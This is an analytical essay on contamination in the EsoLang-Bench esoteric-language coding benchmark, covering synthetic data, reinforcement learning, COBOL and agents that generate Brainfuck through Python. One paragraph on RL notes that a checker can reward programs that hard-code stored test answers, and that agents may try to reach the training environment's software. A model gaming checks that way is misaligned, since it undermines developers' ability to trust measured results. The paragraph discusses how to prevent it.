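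Sharma and Chopra have named INTERCAL, Piet and Malbolge as candidates for later versions. ELVM also has back ends for INTERCAL and Piet, and a route to Malbolge Unshackled, a variant of Malbolge.

This method needs no language model, so it takes only computer time to run. The supply of C programs is enormous, and the compiler can handle more than toy examples. For instance, shinh reports running a small Lisp interpreter on the back ends. A scarcity ratio doesn't capture this potential supply, because ELVM is a single repository and most of the programs it could produce don't exist until someone runs it.

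Each compiled program imitates the six-register machine, so it is much longer and slower than one written by a person who knows the language. In an extreme case, irori reports in *A C compiler in Unlambda* that an Unlambda version of the C compiler takes about 37 hours and more than 10 gigabytes of memory to compile itself. A model that had learned to write like ELVM might exceed EsoLang-Bench's step limit for Befunge programs, or Sharma and Chopra's limit of 32,000 tokens per response. A developer could keep only the short, fast programs, or write a compiler that aims for short code, but the gain from training on such data is unknown.

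Compiling also turns problem exposure into solution exposure. A Fibonacci program in C exposes a model to the problem in M08, but the compiled version is a Brainfuck solution, so the model can train on one even if nobody has ever published it. A developer who compiled a large, unfiltered collection of C exercises would probably produce solutions to many of the 80 problems without knowing that the benchmark existed.

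### Translating programs and testing the results

Translations written by a model look more like ordinary code, but many of them are wrong. In 2023, Federico Cassano, John Gouwar and colleagues published a method called MultiPL-T that uses tests to remove the bad ones:

1. A model writes tests for documented Python functions. The researchers discard faulty tests and functions that the tests don't cover well.
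2. The model translates each remaining function into the rarer language, usually several times.
3. A small conventional program translates the tests, which is much easier than translating the function.
4. The researchers run the tests and keep only the translations that pass.

This produced tens of thousands of tested examples for Julia, Lua, OCaml, R and Racket, and training on them improved the models' code in those languages. The team used StarCoder models, which are now very old, but the procedure doesn't depend on them.

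Filtering translated programs works only if the translator sometimes succeeds. In the May results for EsoLang-Bench, every Whitespace program the models wrote was invalid, so a filter would have had nothing to keep. Compiled code doesn't have this problem, because the target language's rules are already built into the compiler.

Developers now use the same generate-and-test approach on a large scale. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes how Nvidia generated training data for CUDA C++, a version of C++ for programming its graphics chips. A model wrote several candidate programs for each task, and Nvidia ran them, discarded the incorrect ones and kept the fastest. Nvidia also collected repairs made by an internal coding agent, each consisting of a faulty program, the error message and the corrected version.

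The same report describes 96,500 synthetic examples for SQL, the standard database query language. They cover three dialects and about 700 subject areas, and Nvidia filtered them with syntax checkers and five model judges. The CUDA and SQL examples show that the method is routine, and Brainfuck repair examples would be just as easy to collect using an interpreter's error messages. But CUDA and SQL are valuable to Nvidia or its customers, so these examples are not evidence that anyone has done the same for Brainfuck.

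### Reinforcement learning with an interpreter

Reinforcement learning doesn't require any solved examples. The model attempts a task, a checker scores the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

Setting up this kind of training for a new language used to take a lot of work. *Agnostics*, which Aleksander Boruch-Gruszecki, Yangtian Zi and colleagues published in 2025, avoids most of that work by judging a program only on what it prints. The same checker then works for every language, given a short configuration file for running its code. The team trained models in Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran. They report that a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 rivalled open models with 16 to 70 billion parameters.

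EsoLang-Bench's harness works the same way, so applying the *Agnostics* method to Brainfuck would require little new software. Getting the model to succeed often enough to learn would be harder.

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each task, and training compares them with one another. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) uses a simple version of this comparison:

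```
advantage of an attempt = its reward
                          − average reward of all attempts at the task
```

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts, the number Nvidia used per task for Nemotron 3 Super, at M08, and a passing program earns a reward of 1. If only one attempt passes, its advantage is 0.94 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.06. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

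A model that solves a task once in 40 attempts would succeed at least once in about a third of such groups, which is enough to start learning, but a model that never writes a valid Whitespace program would make no progress however long it trained.

Developers get around this by starting with easier tasks. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues tested the idea in *REASONING GYM* (2025), a paper on a library of training tasks. They trained a small model to spell words backwards, beginning with three-letter words and adding a letter whenever its success rate passed 70% over 20 training steps. It learned faster than a copy that practised on words of all lengths from the start, and ended up more accurate even on the longest words. Brainfuck training could begin with printing one letter and work up to Fibonacci numbers. A developer could also train the model on compiled programs first, to give it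 some grasp of the syntax.

The checker can also reward a program that looks up the stored answers instead of computing them. If a developer used M08's six tests for training, such a program would earn the full reward. Generating new inputs for every attempt would prevent this. The tool-use tasks in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* address a related problem by giving a reward of −0.25 to any attempt in which the model tries to reach the software behind the training environment.

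Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that reinforcement learning in a single environment (a type of task together with its checker) caused severe losses on other benchmarks, while training in 21 environments at once gave stable gains. Reinforcement learning on Brainfuck alone might well damage a model's other skills, but adding Brainfuck to a broad mixture of environments probably wouldn't.

### Brainfuck in a training library

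Developers have access to ready-made Brainfuck training tasks. Stojanovski and colleagues describe Reasoning Gym, a free library of more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. One of its two code tasks is called `bf`. The paper describes this task as finding "the solution" of a Brainfuck program, with adjustable difficulty.

The `bf` task is probably to predict what a program prints, not to write one. The library places it in a category about understanding code, and a third-party summary of *REASONING GYM* shows a version that presents a Brainfuck program and requires its output. The paper refers to "code generation" when discussing this category's scores, but that label doesn't fit the task description.

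A question of this kind might contain the Brainfuck program from the first section that prints the letter A. To answer "A", the model has to follow the pointer, track the two cells and run the loop eight times. Such practice would provide steady language exposure, teaching the model what the eight commands do and how programs print text. But the model wouldn't have to design a program, so this training wouldn't provide a solution to M08. It might still help with M08, since a programmer who can trace code is better at finding mistakes in it.

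The skill seems to have been hard for models in 2025. When Stojanovski and colleagues moved from easy to hard settings, code scores fell by 71.9 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 61.8 points for DeepSeek-R1, more than in any other category they list for these models. The code category combines Brainfuck with one other task, so Brainfuck's share of the drop is unclear.

*Nemotron 3 Super* states that Nvidia trained the model with Reasoning Gym, but it doesn't list the tasks. The model may therefore have trained on `bf`. Nvidia has published most of its training environments, so outsiders may be able to check.

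Experiments that use the Reasoning Gym library don't necessarily use every task in it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) lists 40 tasks selected for its experiments, and `bf` isn't one of them. But adding `bf` takes very little effort. The documentation page *reasoning gym env* explains how to load the library into another training system, where the user names the tasks and can give each one a weight.

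This evidence weakens the argument that training on Brainfuck tasks would be "economically irrational". Developers look for puzzles that a computer can generate and mark automatically, and Brainfuck suits this because it has only eight commands and its programs give exact outputs. A developer can find such tasks useful without wanting Brainfuck programs or a high score on EsoLang-Bench. But the evidence does not show that any of the five models in the May results trained on them. Nvidia made none of the five, and their developers may not use Reasoning Gym at all.

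The cost-benefit comparison in the previous section should therefore also include a task's value as practice for other skills. Stojanovski and colleagues found some evidence that puzzles have this value. Training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on algorithm puzzles raised its score on the library's algebra tasks from 23.8% to 52.9%. Training another copy on mathematical puzzles raised its score on MATH, the set of competition problems, from 48.5% to 58.2%. A Llama model of similar size gained only 1.1 points on MATH, so the benefit varies a lot between models. The transfer experiments didn't test the code tasks separately, so the value of practising on Brainfuck is unknown.

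Developers could also use tasks like these in pre-training. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) describes one synthetic task in which a model runs a restricted Python program and predicts the printed values, and another in which it applies a list of string replacements in order and gives the final string. The second task comes close to running a program in an esoteric language, although it uses none of the five in EsoLang-Bench.

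A year before EsoLang-Bench appeared, researchers had also tested whether models could write programs in two of its languages. The tasks in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (February 2025) included sorting five items in Brainfuck and, in Befunge, computing a factorial and printing the first *k* Fibonacci numbers. The models failed the factorial and Fibonacci tasks. OpenAI's o1 did better than the others overall, which the paper attributes partly to o1's reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

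That paper also prints a Befunge program that computes factorials, a task EsoLang-Bench includes as a medium problem. A single published program would probably have little effect on a large model. More importantly, developers could have known about this kind of test well before March 2026, so EsoLang-Bench's novelty protects its first results slightly less than its publication date suggests.

### How synthetic data can contain the test

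A synthetic training set can include a benchmark's problems even if nobody copied them, because there are only so many simple exercises. Anyone who asks a model for 10,000 beginner's programming tasks will almost certainly get Fibonacci numbers, factorials and greatest common divisors. If the model also writes tested Brainfuck solutions, training on the set causes solution exposure to some of EsoLang-Bench.

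Reasoning Gym's generators include tasks on greatest common divisors, the Caesar cipher (a code that shifts each letter by a fixed amount) and counting prime numbers, all of which also appear in EsoLang-Bench. In Reasoning Gym the model gives the answer directly, whereas in EsoLang-Bench it has to write a program, so the training would make the methods more familiar without supplying the code.

Stojanovski and colleagues say their approach avoids memorisation because no two generated puzzles are identical. For some tasks that can't be true. By default, the task of finding the prime factors of a number uses numbers from 2 to 1,000, so there are only 999 possible questions, and any set of 1,000 must contain a repeat. If the program chooses numbers evenly, a training set of 1,000 questions will cover about 63% of the possibilities. A test from the same generator would then share about 63% of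 its questions with the training set:

```
chance that a test question is in the training set
    = 1 − (998 ÷ 999)^1000
    ≈ 63%
```

Larger ranges solve this problem for tasks with numerical answers. They don't help much when the answer is a program. A program for the Nth Fibonacci number has to work for every N, so changing the numbers in the tests doesn't change the task or its solution.

The model that writes the synthetic data is another possible source of leaks. If a developer used a model that can recite HumanEval, such as ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, to write Python exercises, some of the exercises might be HumanEval problems, and the developer would have no reason to suspect it. Nvidia used models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI and other companies to generate data for Nemotron 3 Super, so such leaks can pass from one company's model to another's.

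Spiesberger and colleagues made the best measurement of overlap so far when they searched Olmo 3's training data and found duplicates of every MBPP problem. They didn't trace each duplicate to its origin, so their figures don't show how many came from synthetic data. But a synthetic duplicate would be just as hard for filters to catch, and their experiment with synthetic rewordings suggests it could raise a model's score.

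Giagnorio and colleagues checked their Gleam and MoonBit data more carefully than most, by removing files with matching function names and then inspecting shared sequences of eight words or symbols. This check is sensible for published code, but it could miss a generated exercise with a new name and description. A developer who wanted to protect EsoLang-Bench would have to compare what the programs do, for example by running every synthetic program on the benchmark's test inputs and removing those that give the right outputs.

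### Company code, user sessions and commissioned tasks

Private data is harder to assess than synthetic data because outsiders can't generate it themselves to see what it contains. It comes from several sources, which matter to different degrees for rare languages.

Companies hold large amounts of unpublished code, some of it in languages used only inside one organisation. Giagnorio and colleagues chose Gleam and MoonBit as stand-ins for these languages because no public benchmarks exist for the real ones. Their training method makes it fairly cheap for a company to train an open model on its own code. The resulting model would normally stay inside the company, so its training wouldn't affect the scores of public models. An AI developer's internal code, however, can end up in the training data of public models. The CUDA repairs from Nvidia's internal agent, for example, went straight into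 the training data for a model that Nvidia released.

User sessions are the second source. A coding assistant receives whatever its users are working on, including code they would never publish, and the terms of service determine whether the provider may train on it. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that Nvidia used conversations from LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers, along with more recent preference data that the company had collected.

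For EsoLang-Bench, the most relevant sessions may be the benchmark's own test runs. Sharma and Chopra reached all five models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to the companies that host them. Those companies received the problem descriptions and, when the models were allowed several attempts, the expected outputs. This did no extra harm, because the 80 problems were going to be public anyway. Such exposure matters more for the private problems planned for later versions, which stop being fully private the first time someone tests a model on another company's servers. Testers can avoid this by running downloadable models such as Qwen3-235B on their own hardware, but they can't do that with models like GPT-5.4.

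Some developers also license archives from their owners. Stack Overflow, the programming question site, signed agreements with Google and OpenAI in 2024. Such licences probably matter little for esoteric languages, since most of the code is in hobby projects that anyone can read for free.

Finally, developers pay people to create tasks. Turing's *Reasoning datasets* advertises training data made up of programming problems and step-by-step solutions checked by humans. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* covers five training runs on this kind of material, one each for software engineering, following constraints, using tools, reading charts and working with documents. Each run trained a small set of added weights on top of the same model.

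Neither source mentions esoteric languages. Paying people to write Brainfuck tasks would make little sense, because a computer can generate and check them more cheaply. Commissioned work is more useful for tasks that require knowledge that is hard to find publicly, as COBOL tasks do.

### COBOL is rare in public but valuable

COBOL is a business programming language that dates from 1959 and still runs many systems at banks, insurers and government agencies. Little of this code is public. X-COBOL, a dataset that researchers assembled from GitHub and published in 2023, contains only 84 repositories. Although the dataset doesn't include every public repository, its size gives an idea of how little material researchers had.

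Private holdings of COBOL are enormous, although estimates differ widely. Reuters reported 220 billion lines in use in 2017. Micro Focus, which sold COBOL software and had an interest in a high figure, estimated 775 to 850 billion lines from a 2022 survey. At roughly ten tokens per line, the Reuters estimate comes to 2.2 trillion tokens and the Micro Focus estimate to about 8 trillion, more than half the size of Llama 3's training data.

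Demand is also strong for models that can work with COBOL, because many of the programmers who know it are retiring and replacing an old banking system is expensive and risky. IBM has sold an AI tool for translating COBOL into Java since 2023. In 2024 the start-up Bloop translated HumanEval into COBOL and trained models specifically to write the language. Such training has an obvious commercial purpose, unlike training a model specifically for Unlambda.

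A count of public repositories is not enough to establish that COBOL suits a contamination-resistant benchmark. Premise 1, that little public code exists, would appear to hold, but premise 2 would be false because developers have an obvious commercial reason to train on the language. A high score might come from training on customer-supplied COBOL, commissioned exercises or synthetic programs, none of which would appear in the repository count.

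The leading models have not necessarily trained on the large private holdings of COBOL, because banks treat the code that moves their customers' money as confidential and few are likely to give it to an AI company for general training. Demand matters more than the amount of existing code, because any developer can generate COBOL programs, test them with GnuCOBOL, a free compiler, and use them for reinforcement learning without access to a bank's systems.

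The amount of public code and the commercial value of a language can therefore vary independently, as these examples show:

| Language | Public code | Private code | Commercial demand for models that write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21.5 million GitHub repositories | Very large | Very high |
| Scratch | Millions of projects on its own website | Little | Low |
| COBOL | Little | Hundreds of billions of lines | High |
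| One company's internal language | None | Varies | High for that company |
| MoonBit | 400 GitHub repositories in July 2025 | Probably little | Low, but could grow |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 tagged GitHub repositories | Probably almost none | Negligible |
| Unlambda | 25 tagged GitHub repositories | Probably almost none | Negligible |

Scratch is a visual language for teaching children to program. Unlike COBOL, it has a vast number of public projects but little commercial demand for models that can write it. Model developers therefore have little reason to train for a Scratch benchmark, but a model could still have learned many of the answers from projects that children have shared.

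A test in a company's internal language would be very hard to contaminate as long as the company kept the language to itself. The benchmark would become worth running if the company hired an AI developer to supply a model that could use the language. But the developer would then need documentation, examples and probably some of the test tasks, and it could use these to train the model for the benchmark.

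## What low scores in rare languages show

If a developer had trained a model on a lot of Brainfuck or Befunge code, whether public, private or synthetic, the model should be able to write programs in that language. The first EsoLang-Bench results show very little of that ability. The top models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than nine in any one esoteric language. Sharma and Chopra attribute most of this gap to the scarcity of code in the five languages. The awkwardness of the languages could also produce such scores, and the published results don't separate the two explanations.

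### The experiment and its results

The 80 problems fall into four tiers of 20: Easy, Medium, Hard and Extra-Hard. Sharma and Chopra assigned the tiers before testing any model, by judging how complex each algorithm would be in pseudocode. The tiers therefore reflect a problem's general difficulty rather than its difficulty in Brainfuck.

Five models attempted every problem in every language under five prompting strategies, for a total of 2,000 combinations per model. Every prompt included documentation for the language, and the models had no tools or web access. The table shows the most problems, out of 80, that any model solved.

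| Strategy | What the model gets besides the documentation | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Unlambda | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Nothing | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Few-shot | Three solved problems | 3 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-scaffolding | Up to five revisions, with the interpreter's results after each failure | 5 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Textual self-scaffolding | Revisions, with written advice from a second call to the model | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
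| ReAct | A plan in pseudocode, then revisions with a critic's comments | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The highest score for any model was 11.2%, or nine problems out of 80. Every solved problem was in the Easy tier. In March, Sharma and Chopra also tested two coding agents in Brainfuck and Befunge-98. Codex solved 11 problems in Brainfuck and Anthropic's Claude Code solved 10, and each solved seven in Befunge-98. These were all Easy problems too.

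Interpreter feedback helped most. With it, GPT-5.2 solved nine problems in Befunge-98 instead of two, a statistically significant gain. Adding a second model call to criticise the program brought no measurable benefit over the raw feedback.

Solved examples made little difference. Sharma and Chopra put the average gain at 0.8 percentage points, but their table gives 0.25, with the total across all models and languages rising from 26 solved problems to 31 out of 2,000. They concluded in an ICLR abstract that examples mainly activate what a model learned in training and don't teach it anything new. So few successes are weak evidence for this. Their test gave p = 0.505, so the gain could easily be chance, but with numbers this small the test could also have missed a modest benefit. Examples do seem to help in some rare languages, as in the Pyth experiment by Wang and colleagues.

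### How the programs failed

The harness sorts failures into three kinds. A compile error means the interpreter rejected the program before running it, a runtime error means the program crashed or ran too long, and a logic error means the program finished with the wrong output.

In Brainfuck, 55% to 65% of zero-shot programs had logic errors, while in Unlambda and Whitespace nearly all programs failed to compile. Sharma and Chopra attribute this difference to training data.

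But compile-error rates also depend on how strict a language's syntax is. Almost any text is a legal Befunge program, because the pointer executes whatever characters it reaches. In Unlambda, every backtick needs two expressions after it, so a single missing character makes the program invalid. Two equally bad programmers, one working in each language, would get very different compile-error rates. Sharma and Chopra also found nearly the same pattern of errors in every model. Different companies trained these models, presumably on different data, so the pattern may come more from the languages than from the training.

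Whitespace is the most extreme case, as no model wrote a valid program in it. In March, Sharma and Chopra suspected that tokenisers, which cut text into the units a model works with, might be partly responsible by merging or dropping blank characters. For the May version, they gave models a correct Whitespace program to continue from and found that the tokenisers reproduced it exactly. This rules out the simplest mechanical fault, but models may still have difficulty composing a long program from characters they almost never use on their own.

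The failed programs suggest that models had as much trouble with the answer format as with the language. Even when the prompt told them to output only spaces, tabs and line breaks, they typically wrapped the program in visible formatting or began with an English sentence. According to the May version, the interpreter rejects a program at its first visible character. In the original language, visible characters are comments and have no effect, as stated in both the March description and the documentation that Sharma and colleagues gave their agents in June. An English sentence would probably break the program under either rule, because the spaces between its words would count as code. The stricter rule would also reject a correct program that contained a harmless comment.

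The scarcity of public Whitespace code can't fully explain the score of zero in that language. The May version lists GPT-5.4 at zero, but three of the June agents, including GPT-5.4, solved every Whitespace problem once they could create files and run code. The amount of public code had hardly changed between May and June.

### Rarity and scores across the five languages

If scarcity caused the low scores, models should do better in the more common of the five languages. A rank correlation tests this by comparing the languages' order by number of tagged repositories with their order by best score for any model. It is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

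| Language | Rank by repositories | Best score | Rank by score | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 1 | 6.2% | 2 | 1 |
| Whitespace | 2 | 0% | 5 | 9 |
| Befunge-98 | 3 | 11.2% | 1 | 4 |
| Unlambda | 4 | 1.2% | 4 | 0 |
| Shakespeare | 5 | 2.5% | 3 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 18, and with five languages the formula gives:

```
rank correlation = 1 − (6 × 18) ÷ (5 × (5² − 1))
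                 = 0.1
```

Among these five languages, rarity rank barely predicts score rank. This is only weak evidence against the claim that scores fall steadily with scarcity. Most projects with the `whitespace` tag seem to have nothing to do with the language, and correcting for that would move Whitespace down to third or fourth place by repositories and raise the correlation to 0.5 or 0.6. Even 0.6 could easily be chance, because five languages in random order would produce a correlation at least that high about one time in six. The scores are also so low that Unlambda and Shakespeare are only one solved problem apart.

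Adding Python and JavaScript raises the correlation to about 0.67, since both are very common and have perfect scores. This comparison makes scarcity look so important, but Python, unlike Brainfuck, was also designed to be easy to use.

### Hard by design

Befunge-98 shows how much a language's design can matter. Brainfuck has about 24 times as many tagged repositories, yet the best model solved nearly twice as many problems in Befunge-98. One likely reason is that Befunge has commands for reading and printing whole numbers. Problem E04, adding two integers, needs only five characters:

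```
&&+.@
```

Each `&` reads a number, `+` adds them, `.` prints the result and `@` stops. The `.` command also prints a space after the number, so this program would fail a byte-for-byte comparison. To pass one, the model would have to print the digits another way. A Brainfuck program must itself convert digits to numbers and back, and the one that finally passed in June was 24,500 bytes long.

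The agents' results in March show the same divide within Brainfuck. Codex solved problems that treat the input as characters, such as reversing a string or counting spaces, but failed all eight Easy problems that Sharma and Chopra classify as requiring decimal input or output. They attribute these failures to the scarcity of public Brainfuck code that handles decimal numbers. They may be right, but scarcity and difficulty go together even within a single language. Code that handles decimal numbers in Brainfuck is long and easy to get wrong, which is probably why so little of it exists.

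One result doesn't fit either explanation well. No system solved M17, which asks for a program that replaces the spaces in a string with underscores, or any other Medium problem. A Brainfuck program can solve M17 in fewer than 200 characters by comparing each input character with a single value. Yet Codex solved E17, converting a string to capitals, which requires recognising a whole range of letters. The reason may lie in details of the runs that a problem-by-problem analysis could reveal.

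To test jaseg's objection about difficulty, researchers would have to compare how far performance drops in models and in people. The reference solutions don't provide this comparison, because their author could test each one with an interpreter, while a zero-shot model gets one attempt and can't run its code.

Sharma and Chopra answer the difficulty objection in an appendix to the May version. Besides the Olympiad results and the scores in Rust, they cite AI systems that have made mathematical discoveries. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. An agent based on Gemini worked through 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of Erdős problems. It found solutions that appeared to be new for five of them and solutions that had already been published for another eight. Sharma and Chopra argue that if AI can do this,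 difficulty alone can't push accuracy into single digits.

The Erdős example supports the opposite conclusion, since 13 out of 700 is less than 2%. AlphaEvolve's result isn't comparable because that system generates many candidate programs and keeps the best, whereas most EsoLang-Bench strategies allow at most a handful of attempts. Success at hard mathematics also doesn't show that a model can keep track of a pointer through thousands of commands.

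The appendix also cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which models had to recognise convex functions built up in many steps. Their score on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from about 1.0 at two steps to about 0.2 at 100. Sharma and Chopra point out that this decline is gradual, while EsoLang-Bench scores drop to zero above the Easy tier. However, a gradual loss of reliability can produce a sudden drop when only a perfect program counts. Suppose that a model gets each command right 99% of the time and that any mistake is fatal:

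```
chance that 100 commands are all correct   = 0.99^100   ≈ 37%
chance that 1,000 commands are all correct = 0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.004%
```

This is only an illustration, because real errors aren't independent and a model can reuse a block of correct code. But it shows that moving from a short program to a long one could be enough to turn a fair score into zero. The drop to zero also happened in all five languages, including Brainfuck, which has far more public code than the others. If scarcity determined where scores fell to zero, Brainfuck's should have fallen later.

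Sharma and Chopra accept that only a controlled experiment with an artificial language could show why scores are low. Other researchers have done parts of such an experiment. Giagnorio and colleagues kept the language the same and increased the training, which raised scores on hard MoonBit problems well above zero. So scarcity alone can bring scores close to zero, at least in a language that is easy to use. Petty and colleagues kept exposure at zero and made their invented languages more complex, and accuracy fell sharply. Either scarcity or complexity could therefore cause a very low score, and how much each contributes in Brainfuck or Unlambda is unknown.

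### Problems in the published record

Another problem with the results is that the main result tables are identical in the March and May versions, although the two versions describe different experiments. The May version replaces GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Kimi K2 with Kimi K2.5. It also lists a different sampling temperature and leaves the test cases out of the first prompt.

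The three renamed models have 75 scores in these tables, 34 of them above zero. New models, run with a different prompt and temperature, would be very unlikely to solve exactly the same number of problems in every case. Even repeated runs of the same system usually differ a little. Sharma and colleagues ran each of their six agents three times in four languages, and the number of solved problems varied by one or two in 13 of the 24 combinations of agent and language.

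No explanation, correction or independent repeat of the experiment seems to have been published. Sharma and Chopra's ICLR listing still carried the March abstract in August 2026. The June study used a different set-up, so its scores can't confirm the earlier ones. It's also unclear which Kimi model the June study tested, because the model is called Kimi K2.5 but its identifier in the technical details is `kimi-k2-thinking`, the name of an earlier model from the same company.

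For now, it is safest to treat the March and May tables as one set of results. They don't show that low scores persisted in newer models, and the versions of three of the models tested are uncertain. The versions matter for contamination because newer ones may have trained on different data.

The other problem is that the three solved few-shot examples the May version lists for each prompt come from the 80 test problems, in all five languages and not only in Brainfuck. A model that only copied these answers would solve three of the 80 problems, or 3.75%.

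Of the 25 few-shot scores (five models in five languages), 20 are below three solved problems. The prompts contained 75 answers to copy in total, but the models solved only 31 problems, including any that were not among the examples. At least 44 of the supplied answers therefore didn't lead to a pass. One model solved no Brainfuck problems, although its prompt should have included the answer to E02, which is just `,[.,]`.

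The models may have failed to copy the programs. Or the examples in the actual runs may have differed from the published list, or some of them may not have passed the tests as printed. The raw outputs would show which, since each includes the program the model wrote.

Sharma and Chopra gave models eight attempts at each problem at a higher temperature, and three of the five languages stayed at zero for every model. They conclude that no choice of examples could have raised those scores. But an example that contains the answer should raise the score of any model that can copy it. It is also odd that three languages stayed at zero, because in the main table only two have a zero-shot score of zero for every model.

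Several smaller figures disagree as well:

- On the project's website, Sharma and Chopra put the best model's overall accuracy at 3.8%. In the tables, GPT-5.2 solved 17 of 400 problems with self-scaffolding, which is 4.25%.
- The website attributes 93.4% of Befunge-98 failures to runtime errors and 74.6% of Unlambda failures to compile errors. The March paper reports compile errors of at least 15% in Befunge-98, which would leave no room for 93.4%, and of about 90% or more in Unlambda. The website doesn't specify which models or strategies its figures cover, so the two may describe different runs.
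- A sample Shakespeare solution in the May version contains the line "You are 72." The June documentation gives exactly this line as an example of invalid code.

These errors are too small to change the overall finding that models failed at nearly everything. They matter more for finer comparisons, such as the rank correlation or the gain from examples, where one or two solved problems can change the result.

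### What failure can show about contamination

A low score limits how much a model can have gained from memorised answers, because any working solution it reproduced would have passed. The best model solved 17 of the 400 problem-language combinations with self-scaffolding, so it can't have reproduced working solutions to more than 17. For the other 383, it had no memorised answer that it could use under those conditions.

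A model can score low in a rare language even if the answers were in its training data. It might have trained on a solution too few times to remember it. In the translation experiments by Kocyigit and colleagues, even 100 copies of an answer hardly helped when the model didn't know the language.

A memorised program can also fail the benchmark even if it was correct where it was published. A Brainfuck program that prints the first ten Fibonacci numbers fails M08, which requires only one. Brainfuck interpreters also differ in what they do when a program reads past the end of its input. The benchmark's interpreter stores a zero in the cell, but others store 255 or leave the cell unchanged, so a program written for one of those might loop forever on the benchmark's interpreter.

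If the published list of few-shot examples is accurate, models repeatedly failed problems whose answers were in the prompt. In that case, failing a problem is very poor evidence that its answer was absent from trillions of tokens of training data.

Low scores are even weaker evidence about language exposure. A model may have trained on a lot of Brainfuck and learned what every command does, but still make mistakes in long programs. A pass-or-fail score does not measure what it learned about the commands. Researchers can measure exposure more sensitively when they can see the probabilities a model assigns to each token, which is how Schaeffer and colleagues detected a single copy of a test set.

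## What near-perfect scores by coding agents show

The low scores in rare languages didn't last. In June 2026, Sharma and colleagues gave four of the five languages to coding agents that could create files and run programs, and the best agent solved 319 of the 320 problems. They left out the fifth, Unlambda, because its interpreter was too slow. The table shows the most problems, out of 80, that any system solved in each setting.

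| Language | Models without tools, March and May | Agents, March | Agents, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 5 | 11 | 79 |
| Befunge-98 | 9 | 7 | 80 |
| Whitespace | 0 | Not tested | 80 |
| Shakespeare | 2 | Not tested | 80 |
| Unlambda | 1 | Not tested | Not tested |

### The June experiment

Three Claude models ran in Claude Code, two versions of GPT-5.4 ran in Codex, and Kimi K2.5 ran in OpenCode, a third-party tool. The "xhigh" setting makes GPT-5.4 reason for longer.

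Each session covered all 80 problems in one language, from Easy to Extra-Hard. The agent received a short guide to the language but no solved problems. It could run its programs on its own test inputs without limit and submit up to three programs per problem. The grader reported how many of the six tests a program had passed, but did not show the inputs or the expected outputs. Files were kept between problems, so the agent could build on its earlier work.

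The table gives the percentage of problems each agent solved.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80 | 80 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 15 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | 24.7 |
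| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5 | 11.3 |

The software the agents ran in made little difference to their scores. When Sharma and colleagues ran the two best agents again in OpenCode, each solved only one or two fewer problems in Brainfuck and in Befunge-98.

Access to an interpreter can't be the whole explanation either, because the March agents had it too. Claude Code solved 10 Brainfuck problems in March with Opus 4.5 and 64 in June with Opus 4.6. The rules had also changed by June. For example, the new instructions told agents to use all three submissions before giving up on a problem. The experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from the new model and how much from the new rules.

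### Writing Brainfuck through Python

The best agents often used metaprogramming. They wrote a program in a familiar language that generated the Brainfuck program, instead of writing Brainfuck directly.

Problem E04, adding two integers, shows why this helps. Its tests include 999 + 1 and −50 + −25, whose values are too large or too small for a single Brainfuck cell. After its first program failed, Opus 4.6 wrote a Python module that stores each number as a row of cells, with one decimal digit per cell and an extra cell for the sign. This module generated the 24,500-byte program that passed.

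Sharma and colleagues give two versions of this episode. In one, Opus wrote the failed program by hand. In the other, which is a transcript from a session with looser rules, Opus decided to write a generator as soon as it read the problem, and the first generated program passed two of the six tests. Both versions end with a program of exactly 24,500 bytes on the second submission, so they may describe the same session. If so, Opus switched to metaprogramming before the failure, not in response to it.

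A generator is made up of small functions. This one, a simplified version of those in the agents' code, moves a number from one cell to another:

```
def move(src, dst):
    go(src); emit("[-")
    go(dst); emit("+")
    go(src); emit("]")
```

Here `emit` adds text to the Brainfuck program, and `go` adds the arrows needed to reach a given cell. If the pointer starts at cell 0, the Python line `move(0, 3)` produces this Brainfuck:

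```
[->>>+<<<]
```

The model no longer has to count arrows or track the pointer, because the Python program does both. If `move` contains a mistake, the agent corrects it once and regenerates the whole program. The agent also has far fewer symbols to get right, because a short Python program can print thousands of Brainfuck commands.

The agent can then reuse the functions. Opus used the same module for E05, which asks for the product of two integers. The solution took 27,631 bytes of Brainfuck. In the session with looser rules, Opus computed the least common multiple of two numbers by combining its earlier routines for multiplication and the greatest common divisor. GPT-5.4 xhigh independently built a Python class with much the same structure.

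In Whitespace, Opus wrote its generator before attempting the first problem. The generator was an assembler, a program that turns readable commands into the codes a machine or interpreter expects. With S for a space, T for a tab and L for a line break, the command to put 72 on the stack becomes:

```
SSSTSSTSSSL
```

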